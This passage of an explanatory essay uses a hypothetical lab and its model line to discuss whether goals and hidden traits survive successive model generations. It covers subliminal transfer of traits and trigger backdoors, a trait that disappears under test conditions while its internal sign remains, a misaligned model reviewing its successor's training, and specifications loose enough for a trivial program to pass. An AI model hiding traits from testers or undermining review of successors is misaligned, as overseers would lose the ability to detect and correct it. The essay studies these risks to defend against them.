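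Teachers and students in these experiments shared a base model, and the students never matched their teachers. In some of the transfers, the student also had to learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next fragments of text, not just from the teacher's finished text. Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know whether secret loyalties could spread this way. They didn't test a secret loyalty, but testing a backdoor with a trigger is a step toward that.

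To defend itself, Fenwick could pretrain Wren 2 from new random weights or avoid training it on Wren's output. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also describes a way to identify an inherited trait from the changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

### Ten generations of owls

A single handover doesn't show what happens over a long series of them, so Vo and colleagues repeated the number experiment ten times with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each new student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers from the student before it. On a set of questions about choosing an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untrained model never mentioned owls.

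The researchers also compared each student's internal calculations with the original model's. When they removed the general instructions present during training, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but the internal sign of the trait remained for every question. When they added one of these students' internal changes to the original model, that model began to mention owls. If Fenwick tested a successor under the wrong conditions, it could conclude that an inherited trait was gone when the model had only stopped showing it.

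The experiment followed three series. The researchers chose two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. In a fourth series, the trait died out at once because the teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers and little of its output passed the filter. The results therefore show that an unwanted trait can last for ten generations, but not that it usually does.

### The arithmetic of repeated handover

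Fenwick cares more about whether its intended goals survive. If each generation preserves them with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that they survive $n$ handovers is $p^n$. After twenty handovers, that chance is about 0.82 if $p=0.99$ and about 0.36 if $p=0.95$. A laboratory that accepted a 95% success rate for each model would probably lose its intended goals within twenty handovers.

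Correcting failures between generations greatly improves the odds. Suppose $p$ is 0.95, but Fenwick catches 80% of failures before the new model builds anything and successfully retrains the model each time. Then only 1% of handovers fail unnoticed, and the chance for twenty generations rises back to 0.82.

Fenwick might also repair a failure later. Let $g$ be the chance that the current generation has the intended goals, and suppose that Fenwick has a 20% chance of restoring lost goals at each handover. The chance for the next generation is then

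$$g_{\text{next}}=0.95g+0.2(1-g)$$

This settles at 0.8, however many generations follow. Without the repairs, it would keep falling towards zero. The 20% figure is an assumption, and it would probably fall if later models became harder for people to understand. Anthropic warns of a similar possibility, in which rare misbehaviour becomes more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors.

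Fenwick's chances can also be better if the handovers aren't independent. Suppose it uses the same method every time, and there is a 5% chance that the method has a flaw that always destroys the goals, which repeating the method can't restore. Otherwise, the method works every time, so the goals have a 95% chance of surviving twenty handovers instead of 36%.

A more dangerous correlation is between losing the goals and losing the ability to notice the loss. If Wren 4 has the wrong goals and also reviews the training of Wren 5, the chance of repair might fall from 20% to zero just when Fenwick needs it. Real values of $p$ won't stay constant either. In the owl experiment, the share of the behaviour that survived each step rose from about 0.86 in the early generations to 0.93 in the later ones. Nobody has measured this for a whole set of goals.

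### What could carry trust forward

Omohundro proposed a "scaffolding strategy" to avoid relying on an unchecked series of handovers. Builders use a temporary frame to keep a stone arch from collapsing until the last stone is in place. Similarly, people would first build an AI system under strict, mathematically proven limits on what it could do. They would use it to help design and verify a more powerful one, and remove limits only after proving that the next stage was safe. The provably compliant hardware that he later proposed with Tegmark could enforce those limits.

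The early systems would have to be weak enough to verify but capable enough to help, and it isn't clear that any system is both. Nobody can yet prove much about a network like Wren. Competitors could also skip this stage and move faster. OpenAI, which is trying to build an automated researcher by March 2028, says it doesn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

A small proof checker written by people offers more modest support. Wren 20 could write a program and a proof that it meets a specification, and Fenwick could check the proof with the same few hundred lines of code it used for Wren. The checker stays the same through all twenty handovers, so if it had a 99% chance of being sound at the start, it has the same chance at the end.

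The weakness is in the specification. Suppose Fenwick asks for a list-sorting program and requires a proof that its output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order. People can spot that mistake, but they would have much more trouble finding one in a specification of several thousand pages, especially if Wren had written it.

Fenwick could also ask a model from another company to review Wren's work. A hidden trait in Wren is less likely to appear in a model built on a different base. But the two companies may have trained on much of the same web text and used the same compilers and chips. The studies of transfer through ordinary text suggest that their models could also come to share traits if both companies train on AI-generated writing from the web. Two models can also miss the same flaw because neither is good enough to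 find it.

Finally, Fenwick could keep earlier versions offline, where later models can't alter them. It could use the original Wren to review a successor's code, or start again from it if something went wrong. Along with the weights, Fenwick would need to save the training data and tools it had before Wren began to contribute to them. Every student in the owl series began as a fresh copy of the original model, and the trait came back each time because it was in the data.

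The original Wren might understand too little of its successor's code to review it well, and it could have an undetected backdoor of its own. If Wren 5 earned most of Fenwick's income, starting again from the original Wren would also mean giving up that income over a suspicion the staff might not be able to prove.
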